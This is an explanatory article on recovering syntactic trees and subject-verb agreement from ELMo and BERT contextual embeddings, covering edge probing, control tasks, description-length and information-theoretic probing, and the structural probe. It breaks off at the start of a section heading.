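# Recovering syntactic trees and agreement from contextual word embeddings

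## Word vectors, parse trees and agreement

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Modern language models are neural networks, which compute only with numbers, so they represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers. Linguists divide a sentence into parts that contain smaller parts, and draw the result as a tree. From 2018 on, researchers looked for these trees in the vectors of language models, and tested whether the models follow grammatical rules that depend on the trees. The models had learned from plain text, without being given any trees or rules.

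### Fixed and contextual word vectors

A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and the output of one layer is the input to the next (Linzen and Baroni, 2020, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*). The weights start out random. During training, the network computes an output for each example, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error on that example.

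The same procedure produces vectors for words, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. In Linzen and Baroni's illustration, *table* has the vector (1, 2.5, 3), *desk* has (1.2, 2.5, 2.8) and *dog* has (2.1, −3, 4). The straight-line distance from *table* to *desk* is about 0.3, and from *table* to *dog* about 5.7. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but distance is calculated the same way.

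Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word one fixed vector. Stanford NLP's post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes such a system as a function from a vocabulary item to a vector. A contextual model is instead a function of the whole text that maps the words w₁ to w_N together to the vectors h₁ to h_N, one for each word. The word *keys* therefore has different vectors in *The keys to the cabinet rust* and in a sentence about a piano. A contextual embedding is the vector that a model computes for a word in a particular sentence, at a particular layer.

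Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, used the word *play* to compare GloVe with their own contextual model, ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models). In GloVe, the word's nearest neighbours included *playing*, *game*, *players* and *football*, a mix of nouns and verbs mostly related to sport. With ELMo, they could search for the nearest occurrence of *play* in another sentence. The nearest match for a baseball player's spectacular play was in another sentence about sport, and the match for a Broadway play that an actress had signed up for was in a sentence about actors.

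### What ELMo and BERT learned to predict

ELMo joins two language models. One is a causal language model, which learns to predict each word from the words before it. The other runs through the sentence in reverse and predicts each word from the words after it. At the word *cabinet* in the example sentence, training would push up the sum

log p(cabinet | The keys to the) + log p(cabinet | rust)

and would do the same at every other position. Peters and colleagues trained ELMo in this way on about 30 million sentences. Both directions use long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which go through a sentence one word at a time and carry a running record forward. ELMo has two LSTM layers above a bottom layer that works only from the letters of the word, so each word has three vectors, and the lowest of them does not depend on context.

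The layers were good for slightly different things. A simple classifier using the first LSTM layer gave 97.3% of words the right part of speech, against 96.8% using the second. The second layer was better for telling apart the senses of a word, with a score of 69.0 against 67.4 for the first. The gaps are small, but they are one reason to say which layer a vector comes from.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) considered it a weakness that ELMo trains its two directions separately and only then joins the results. They wanted every layer to use the words on both sides at once. Ordinary next-word training doesn't allow this, because in a network with several layers the model could indirectly see the word it has to predict through that word's neighbours. They instead picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and trained the model to recover the originals. They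 replaced only 80% of these with a mask symbol, because the symbol would not occur when people later used the model. They replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. If *keys* is masked in *The keys to the cabinet rust*, the verb form *rust* is a clue that the missing noun is plural.

BERT was also trained on a second task, telling whether one passage followed another in the source text or came from somewhere else. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. The larger version therefore computes 144 contextual embeddings for the six words of the example sentence, if each word is a single token. BERT splits rarer words into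 pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so a researcher who wants one vector per word has to combine the vectors of the pieces.

BERT is a transformer. Each layer builds a new vector for every token from a weighted mixture of the vectors in the layer below, with weights computed afresh for each sentence. Unlike an LSTM, a transformer does not keep a running record that it updates word by word. Word order comes from a vector for each position, which is included in the input to the first layer. The design has no built-in representation of phrases or trees.

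GPT, a 2018 model from OpenAI, has almost the same design as the smaller BERT, except that each token can draw only on tokens to its left. In a causal model like this, the vector for *keys* is the same whatever comes after it, while in BERT it may include information about the later word *rust*. ELMo and BERT have since been superseded, and most of the large chat models of 2026 are causal.

Stanford NLP hypothesize that a model picks up syntax from such training because syntax helps it predict text. In their example, *The chef who went to the store was out of food*, the words *the store was out of food* appear consecutively, but the chef is the one without food. A likely next sentence describes the chef stocking up on ingredients and returning to the restaurant, and a model that had linked *was* to *chef* would predict it better. This is a reason to expect some trace of syntax in the model,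 though cruder cues might also be enough for prediction.

### Heads, links and distances

In *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021), the main word of a phrase is its head, and the other parts are the head's dependents. The head of *the keys to the cabinet* is *keys*, because the phrase refers to keys and *to the cabinet* only identifies which ones. A dependency tree applies this idea to a whole sentence. It links each word to exactly one other word, its head, except for the root, which is usually the main verb.

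Universal Dependencies (UD) is a scheme for annotating such trees consistently across languages. The name also refers to the collection of annotated texts, or treebanks, that follow the scheme. The scheme has 37 types of link, according to *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020). The table shows the UD analysis of *The keys to the cabinet rust*, which follows the pattern for *the office of the president* on UD's *nmod* page. Linear distance is how many positions apart two words are, and tree distance is the number of links on the path between them.

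| Position | Word | Head | Type of link (UD label) | Linear distance to *rust* | Tree distance to *rust* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | keys | determiner (det) | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | keys | rust | subject (nsubj) | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | to | cabinet | preposition (case) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | the | cabinet | determiner (det) | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | cabinet | keys | modifier of a noun (nmod) | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | rust | none | root | 0 | 0 |

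*Cabinet* is closer to the verb *rust* in word order, but *keys* is closer in the parse tree. *Cabinet* is right next to *rust* but two links away, by way of *keys*, which is four positions from the verb and linked to it directly.

The tree distances between all pairs of words also determine the tree, except for which end of each link is the head, as Stanford NLP point out. The six words form fifteen pairs, and the five pairs at distance 1 are the tree's five links.

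Parts of a parse tree are set by convention. UD generally links content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives) directly to each other and attaches function words, such as *the* and *to*, to the content words. This is meant to make languages comparable. English *from the room* is a single word in Finnish, *huoneesta*, with a case ending, and UD links the verb to the word for "room" in both languages. Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* guidelines acknowledge that many versions of dependency grammar do the opposite. The older Stanford Dependencies scheme, as Universal Dependencies' *case* page notes, put the preposition between the two nouns. In that scheme, *cabinet* is linked to the verb *rust* through *to* and *keys*, which makes it three links away instead of two.

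Three of the five links in the example attach a function word, and Nivre and colleagues themselves call the status of such links controversial. A low score against UD trees could therefore mean that a model's vectors encode no syntax, or that they encode a different but defensible analysis of function words.

The path between subject and verb is short, but its length depends on the example. Under the Universal Dependencies (UD) guidance on predicates, a form of *be* that connects a subject to a description is a function word, and the description is the head of the clause. In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the root is therefore *table*, and *keys* and *are* both attach to it, which puts them two links apart. With a full verb like *rust*, the subject attaches directly to the verb that agrees with it, so they are one link apart.

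The UD collection has grown from 10 languages in January 2015 to 186 languages and 339 treebanks in November 2025, according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*. *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026) describes the May 2026 release, which holds about 2.3 million sentences. Researchers still use UD to study recent models. In a paper in Çöltekin and Dobrovoljc's *Proceedings of the Ninth Workshop on Universal Dependencies (UDW 2026)*, Hiroshi Matsuda and Masayuki Asahara tracked the syntactic abilities of the open model OLMo-2 in 33 UD languages across 24 stages of its training.

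### Agreement and attractors

In English subject-verb agreement, the form of a present-tense verb depends on the number (singular or plural) of the head of its subject, as in *the key rusts* and *the keys rust*. In *The keys to the cabinet rust*, the head is the plural *keys*, so the verb is *rust*, regardless of the singular *cabinet*. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) sets out this rule and made agreement a standard test for neural networks.

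An attractor is a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, as *cabinet* does here. Linzen and Baroni trace the term to the psychologists Bock and Miller, who in 1991 studied the mistakes speakers make when such a noun intervenes. In *The keys to the cabinets rust*, the intervening noun *cabinets* is not an attractor, because it is plural like *keys*.

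Attractors are useful because they separate the grammatical rule from simpler rules that often give the same answer. "Agree with the most recent noun" works for *the keys rust* and for most English sentences, since the most recent noun is usually the subject, but it wrongly gives *rusts* on the example sentence. "Agree with the first noun" works on the example but fails on *Near the cabinets the key rusts*. Looking back over a fixed number of words also fails, because the distance between subject and verb has no upper limit. One of Linzen and colleagues' sentences puts ten words between *building* and *is*, and the example can be extended indefinitely by putting the cabinet in a room, the room behind a staircase, and so on.

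Linzen and colleagues built a pair of sentence openings that shows this more clearly. After *The toys of the boy*, the next verb should be plural, to match *toys*. After *The toys that the boy*, it should be singular, to match *boy*, as in *the toys that the boy likes*. The openings differ only in one function word, which determines which noun is the subject of the next verb. A rule that looks only at the sequence of nouns can't get both right.

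Linguists see this as an instance of a general principle. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues argue in *Structures, Not Strings* (2015) that the rules of language refer to hierarchical structure and ignore linear order, even though rules about order would be much simpler to compute. Another of their examples is the English word *anybody*, which needs a negative. *The book I bought did not appeal to anybody* is fine, but the sentence is bad without *not*. *Anybody* comes after the negative here, while the comparable Japanese word, *nani-mo*, comes before its negative, so the two languages cannot share a rule based on order. They also make the separate and much more disputed claim that children are born with structures specific to language.

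A system can get agreement right without building a full tree, even though the rule for agreement refers to structure. To choose *rust*, it has to identify *keys* as the head of the subject and retain its plural number until the verb. This takes more than word order, because the system must discount *cabinet*. But it does not need to represent the links from *to* and *the* to *cabinet*.

### Three questions about a model and its grammar

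The claim that a language model has learned syntax can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

To test whether syntax can be read from the vectors, researchers freeze the model and train a probe, a small separate model, to predict the tree from the vectors alone. If the probe recovers the link between *keys* and *rust*, the vectors contained that information in a form the probe could extract. Stanford NLP warn that this is a stand-in for what people really want to know, which is whether the model learned the phenomenon.

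The tree might be recoverable from BERT's vectors even if BERT fills in verb forms on some other basis. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, repeats a caution from earlier work that finding a pattern in the vectors doesn't show how the model uses it. An agreement test examines the model's choice of verb. A causal model passes on the example sentence if it gives *rust* a higher probability than *rusts* after *The keys to the cabinet*. Passing shows that the choice fits the agreement rule, but not what computation produced it. To test whether the model uses the syntax in its vectors, researchers intervene by changing the vectors and checking whether the choice of verb changes.

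It is less clear what would show that a model knows grammar. People who know English sometimes make a verb agree with an attractor instead of its subject, so a few such errors do not prove that a model lacks this knowledge. High accuracy on ordinary sentences is not conclusive either, because agreeing with the most recent noun often gives the right verb form. A language model's probabilities also depend on much besides grammar. It may assign *The keys to the cabinet rust* a very low probability simply because people seldom write about rusting keys.

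## What a probing classifier can show

Probes, also called probing classifiers, can test for many properties besides parse trees. To probe BERT for parts of speech, a researcher runs BERT on sentences in which linguists have labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, trains the probe to predict those labels from BERT's vectors, and scores the probe on other sentences. The researcher keeps BERT frozen because training could otherwise adapt its vectors to the new task, and the probe's score would no longer reflect what BERT had learned from predicting text.

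A probe can score low even when the vectors contain the information, because that kind of probe may be unable to extract it. A high score also means little on its own. *The* is a determiner in practically every sentence, so a probe can label it correctly from a vector that identifies the word and nothing else about the sentence. Much of the debate over probing is about what to compare a score with.

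### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, built a set of tasks that all use the same kind of probe. They called the method edge probing because it breaks a tree or other annotation into single labelled links (edges, in graph terms) and tests each one separately. One such link is between *keys* and *rust* in *The keys to the cabinet rust*.

1. The frozen model computes vectors for every token in the sentence. If the model has several layers, the probe can take a weighted average of them, with weights that it learns for each task.
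2. The researcher marks two spans of text, here *keys* and *rust*. Spans can be longer than a word, and some tasks need only one.
3. The probe merges the vectors inside each span into a single vector, a step called pooling. It has no access to the vectors outside the spans.
4. A small neural network takes the two pooled vectors and gives each possible label a probability. The correct label is "subject".

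The probe never receives the words *to the cabinet*, so whatever it gets right about the wider sentence must come from the vectors of *keys* and *rust*. But the researcher has already selected two linked words, so the probe only has to classify the type of link. The structural probe addresses the harder problem of finding the links.

The set covers eight kinds of task. Three are syntactic: parts of speech, phrase types and types of dependency link. The other five are more about meaning: types of named entity (person, organisation), semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), relations such as cause and effect, and proto-roles. Proto-roles are finer properties of a participant, such as whether someone who pushes is aware of pushing. Tenney and colleagues scored all the tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of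 predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe predicts.

The study uses three baselines. The lexical baseline gives the same probe only the model's context-free word vectors. The window baseline adds a small trained network that also uses one or two neighbouring words on each side. The third baseline, a random encoder, is a copy of ELMo that keeps the trained word layer but has random weights above it. The table compares the lexical baseline with the full model for ELMo and the larger BERT.

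| Task | ELMo, words alone | ELMo, full | BERT-large, words alone | BERT-large, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Phrase types | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependency link types | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entity types | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Core semantic roles | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other semantic roles | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
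| Coreference, ordinary text | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |
| Proto-roles (first of two datasets) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 82.4 |

With ELMo, context added about 15 points for phrase types and 14 for dependency links, but only 5 for proto-roles and nothing for pronouns that take some reasoning about the situation to resolve. Semantic roles show the same pattern. Core roles, such as who acted and who was acted on, depend closely on syntax and gained 19 points, while roles such as purpose and cause gained 9. Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors improve on context-free ones largely in syntax. Relations gained 22 points even though they are semantic, but many of them can be guessed from a single word such as *caused*. When the researchers gave the lexical baseline an unordered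 list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of that gain.

The contrast is weaker for BERT-large. Its gain on ordinary coreference was about 16 points, as large as its gain on dependency links. The finding is therefore better supported for ELMo than for contextual embeddings in general.

The other two baselines show where the gains came from. Averaged over the tasks, one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo, and two on each side closed 79%. For phrase types, two words were enough to match ELMo. Most of the useful context was therefore very close by. But as the number of words between a dependent and its head rose from zero to eight, ELMo's score on link types fell by only 7 points, while the scores of the window and random baselines fell rapidly. ELMo's learned weights accounted for over 70% of its improvement on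 the lexical baseline. The rest came from the architecture alone, since even random weights mix some information about a word's neighbours into its vector.

### Do the layers follow an order?

Older language software often worked as a pipeline in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out roles and references. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probing with two measures to check whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

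One measure uses the weights that the probe learns for averaging the layers. If s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ and the weights sum to one, the centre of gravity is the sum of ℓ × s(ℓ) over all layers. The other measure uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(ℓ) is the rise in score when the probe gains layer ℓ, the expected layer is

Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed from layer 1 upwards.

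If the first layer adds 6 points, the second 3 and the third 1, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 1.5.

They reported that, on both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. They did not claim that BERT handles every sentence in this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on lower layers labelled *toronto* as a place. In higher layers, after the semantic-role probe had labelled *toronto* as the one being smoked, the entity label changed to an organisation, the team. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, but the useful information for each task was spread over several layers.

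Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, statistically tested the ordering that earlier work had judged by looking at the scores. The expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93), but the centre of gravity did not (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). They also objected to the expected layer itself, which is 12.5 if a task's gains are spread evenly over the 24 layers of BERT-large but much lower if most of the gains come in the first few. The most semantic tasks had the most evenly spread gains, so their higher expected layers may reflect only that spread. The largest single gain came within the first four layers for every task, and at the first layer for six of the eight.

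Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate weights for layers and for word positions in each sentence, and ran it from 20 random starting points. They used ten tasks from another collection, divided into surface properties (such as sentence length), syntax and semantics. The rank correlation between a task's level and the layer with the most weight was 0.50 for all ten tasks, but only 0.13 without the surface tasks. The layers with the most weight also changed with the sentence and the random start. The weights for word positions were steadier, and a probe for whether the subject is singular or plural put most of its weight on the subject noun at nearly every layer.

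This second test also has a weakness. The collection classifies subject number and verb tense as semantic, and Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer who doubted that label. If these properties are partly syntactic, we would expect them to share layers with the syntactic tasks. Still, the evidence for a strict sequence in BERT is weak. Surface properties are easiest to extract from the lower layers, but syntax and semantics overlap in the layers above.

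### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences may do well because the probe itself has learned the task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure a probe's capacity to do this. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones, but gives every occurrence of a word the same label. The table shows an invented example.

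| Word | In *The keys to the cabinet rust* | In *Rust covers the keys* | Control label, always |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | noun |
| keys | noun | noun | verb |
| to | preposition | | determiner |
| cabinet | noun | | adjective |
| covers | | verb | noun |
| rust | verb | noun | preposition |

The control task gives *rust* the same arbitrary label in every sentence, while its real label depends on the sentence. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word from its vector and applying a memorized label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

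For dependency trees, the real task was to identify each word's head. In the control version, each word type was randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. If *cabinet* was assigned to the last word, its "head" is *rust* in the example and the final word in any other sentence.

Hewitt and Liang used the first LSTM layer of ELMo and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English. They compared probes with and without a hidden layer, an extra layer of units between input and output. The simplest probes were linear for parts of speech and bilinear for syntactic heads. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by combining their vectors through a single table of weights.

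| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads | Hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads | Hidden layer, weights kept small | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

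For parts of speech, the large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on the control task. The real task required almost none of the extra capacity, and cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on it. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably make probes with hidden layers more selective. For syntactic heads, the probes with hidden layers were the most accurate even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them for selectivity, which suggests that a bilinear probe misses some of the information about trees.

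Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Like Peters and colleagues' classifier, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better because it makes words easier to identify, and that knowing the word is often enough to predict its part of speech. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, but with a selectivity of only 20.6.

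Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticize this control in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with a default guess for unknown words. Choosing probes by selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorizing, though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often mistook *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.* for a plural name, perhaps because it combined separate cues for "plural" and "name". Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that less selective probes can misrepresent a model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer errors overall and is therefore less misleading.

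*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that gives the task to the language model through a prompt instead of adding a classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by selectivity, the gap between the two scores, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The proposed explanation is that the language model's own representations can help with the control task, so a high score on it is not due to the probe alone.

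Low selectivity removes a reason for confidence in a probing result without showing that the result is wrong. A probe that scores 93% on random labels can memorize, but it may not have relied on memorization for the real labels.

### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data or numbers of weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for these differences. In their setup, Alice has both the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

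With 45 parts of speech and no probe, sending each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits. With a shared probe, it takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. That is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits if p is 0.99. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to get it to him.

The online code does this indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the full price. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all of the labels. For K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

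t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in block i + 1 | vectors, probe trained up to tᵢ).

If the vectors have a clear structure for the task, the probe predicts well after a few examples, and the later blocks take few bits to send. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unneeded units during training. The two codes gave similar results. The table gives the online code results for ELMo, with part-of-speech labels and Hewitt and Liang's random controls.

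| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Code length, real (kilobits) | Code length, control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels (the control task) than on real ones, yet the random labels took far more bits to transmit. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but none encoded them in fewer bits than the real ones. The variational code showed a similar contrast in probe size. At layer 1, the probe trained on real labels kept 55 and 35 units in its last two layers, while the probe trained on random labels kept 272 and 260.

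Which ELMo layer best represents parts of speech depends on whether we measure code length or selectivity. The code for the real labels is shortest at layer 1, while selectivity is highest at layer 2. In the control task, random labels need a much longer code at layer 2 because the identity of the word is harder to recover there. That difficulty raises layer 2's selectivity, but it does not shorten the code for the real labels.

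Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a random encoder on the edge-probing tasks. Describing the phrase-type labels took 1,149 kilobits with the context-free layer, 1,081 with the random encoder and 570 with ELMo's first trained layer, so nearly all of the reduction came from training. For the types of dependency links, the figures were 175, 106 and 74 kilobits, so random mixing of neighbouring words accounted for about two thirds of the reduction. A good score on link types is therefore weaker evidence of learned syntax than a good score on phrase types.

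Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced the good performance of random encoders to the test data. In 17 datasets, they counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label, which a probe can get right from memory. In the English Web Treebank, such items made up 90% of the test items for parts of speech and 38% of those for link types. After they removed these items, a linear probe identified 69% of link types from BERT and 33% from a random encoder. They conclude that ordinary probes are good enough when the test data is clean, and that description length may not be needed for large datasets.

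Ray Choudhury and Kalra's results are less encouraging for the more basic task of deciding whether two words are linked at all. A linear probe scored 66.5% with BERT and 62.7% with random weights, and adding a hidden layer raised these scores to 79.3% and 72.7%. A yes-or-no decision leaves less room for a gap between BERT and random weights, and they used only BERT's top layer. But the links make up the tree, and this kind of probe gives much better evidence about their types than about their presence.

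### Can a vector contain more syntax than its sentence?

The most general objection to probing comes from information theory. Let T be a linguistic label, such as a part of speech, and R the vectors from which a probe predicts it. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has R. Their difference is the mutual information:

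I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe should estimate the mutual information between the representations R and the linguistic labels T. No probe can have an average cross-entropy loss below H(T | R), the entropy of the labels given the representations, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. They therefore see no reason to prefer small probes, and they reject the distinction between a probe that finds the structure and one that learns the task.

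The same view has an awkward consequence. Let S be the sentence and R the full list of vectors that BERT computes from it. By the chain rule, the information that S and R together give about T can be divided up in two ways:

I(T; S, R) = I(T; S) + I(T; R | S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R).

BERT is a fixed function, so anyone who has the sentence can compute the vectors, and R adds nothing to S. The term I(T; R | S) is therefore zero. The term I(T; S | R) cannot be negative. It follows that

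I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

This is the data-processing inequality, by which computation on data can lose information about something else but cannot create it. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is very likely for long lists of real numbers, then the sentence can in principle be computed back from the vectors. Applying the inequality to this reverse computation gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), so the two quantities are equal, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence does.

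The proof does not depend on BERT's training and holds equally for a random network, as long as different sentences get different vectors. Mutual information therefore cannot measure what a model has learned, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that using a perfect probe would teach us about the language rather than the vectors.

Their own experiments used real, imperfect probes to compare multilingual BERT with fastText, a system of fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. They estimated that BERT's vectors contained more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than those of single words, so the lower estimates for BERT must be errors. For the types of dependency links, the estimate was higher for BERT in every language, but the largest difference, in English, was 12% of the total entropy.

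That last figure depends on what it is measured against. The English link types had an entropy of 4.48 bits. FastText vectors for the word and its head left 1.00 bit of uncertainty, and BERT's left 0.45. The gain of 0.55 bits is 12% of the total entropy but more than half of the uncertainty fastText left. In Turkish, BERT reduced that uncertainty only from 1.17 bits to 1.12.

The usual reply to the objection is that ease of extraction is what matters. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation, but wrote that they knew of no attempt to define ease of extraction rigorously, except possibly Xu and colleagues' 2020 work on usable information.

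Usable information replaces the ideal predictor with the best one in a chosen family V, for example all linear probes. It is the number of bits by which access to R lowers the prediction cost of the best member of V:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. If the role of *keys* depends on a complicated combination of the words around it, a linear probe may not be able to predict that role from the raw words. Once a network has computed the combination and stored it in the vector, a linear probe can predict the role from the vector. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information and the objection applies again. The restriction on the probe is therefore part of the definition of usable information.

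Conditional probing applies this idea to baselines. The researcher gives one probe a word's context-free vector, gives another both that vector and the contextual one, and measures how much the second improves on the first. This isolates what the contextual vector makes available beyond the word's identity. Description length answers the objection differently. Voita and Titov note that mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, but their total description length also includes the bits needed to describe the probe, which are fewer when the structure is simple.

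### How researchers choose and control probes now

Given these objections, a probing result holds only for a particular family of probes and relative to a particular baseline. The early findings on syntax still hold in this sense. Small probes predict phrase types and dependency types better from ELMo and BERT vectors than from context-free vectors or random encoders, and with ELMo the advantage extends to words that are far apart. These results don't show whether the models use this information.

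Researchers still use the probing tools of 2019 and 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. It takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That claim is too strong, because the standard control rules out only the possibility that the probe memorized labels for individual words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same control to part-of-speech tagging by assigning a random tag to each word in the vocabulary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a description-length probe.

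Other shortcuts need other controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether transplanting a vector will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. The real probes outperform this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For probes of syntax, the corresponding shortcuts are the word's identity and the words right next to it.

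## Parse-tree distance as distance between vectors

Edge probes only label links that the researcher has already found. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) took on the harder task of recovering the whole tree. The tree distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, so Hewitt and Manning looked for these distances in the geometry of the contextual embeddings. Their structural probe is a single linear map, used for every sentence. They hypothesized that, after this map, the squared distance between two word vectors equals the number of links between the two words in the tree.

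### The matrix and its training

Contextual embeddings also carry information about meaning, spelling and position, so there is little reason for the distances between the raw vectors to match a tree. The probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix B, a table of numbers with k rows and m columns, where m is the length of the model's vectors. The result is a new vector of k numbers, each a weighted sum of the original ones. If h_i and h_j are the embeddings of words i and j, the predicted distance is

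d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

To compute the squared distance between two words, the probe subtracts one embedding from the other, multiplies the difference by the matrix B, and sums the squares of the k resulting numbers. The entries of B are the probe's only parameters. BERT-large's embeddings have 1,024 numbers each, so a square B has about a million entries, and a B with 64 rows has about 65,000.

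Training adjusts B to minimize

Σ over sentences (1/n²) Σ over i, j |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|,

where n is the number of words in the sentence and d_T is the tree distance from the treebank. A sentence has n² ordered pairs of words, and dividing by n² prevents long sentences from dominating.

The loss covers every pair of words, and most pairs are not linked. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs but only 19 links. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that this makes the hypothesis very strict, because each word must be the right distance from every other word, not just next to its head. They also expected disputed points of grammar to affect distances less than they affect heads. For example, in *The keys to the cabinet rust*, two words have different heads in UD and in the older Stanford scheme, but no distance changes by more than one link.

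### The example sentence as points in space

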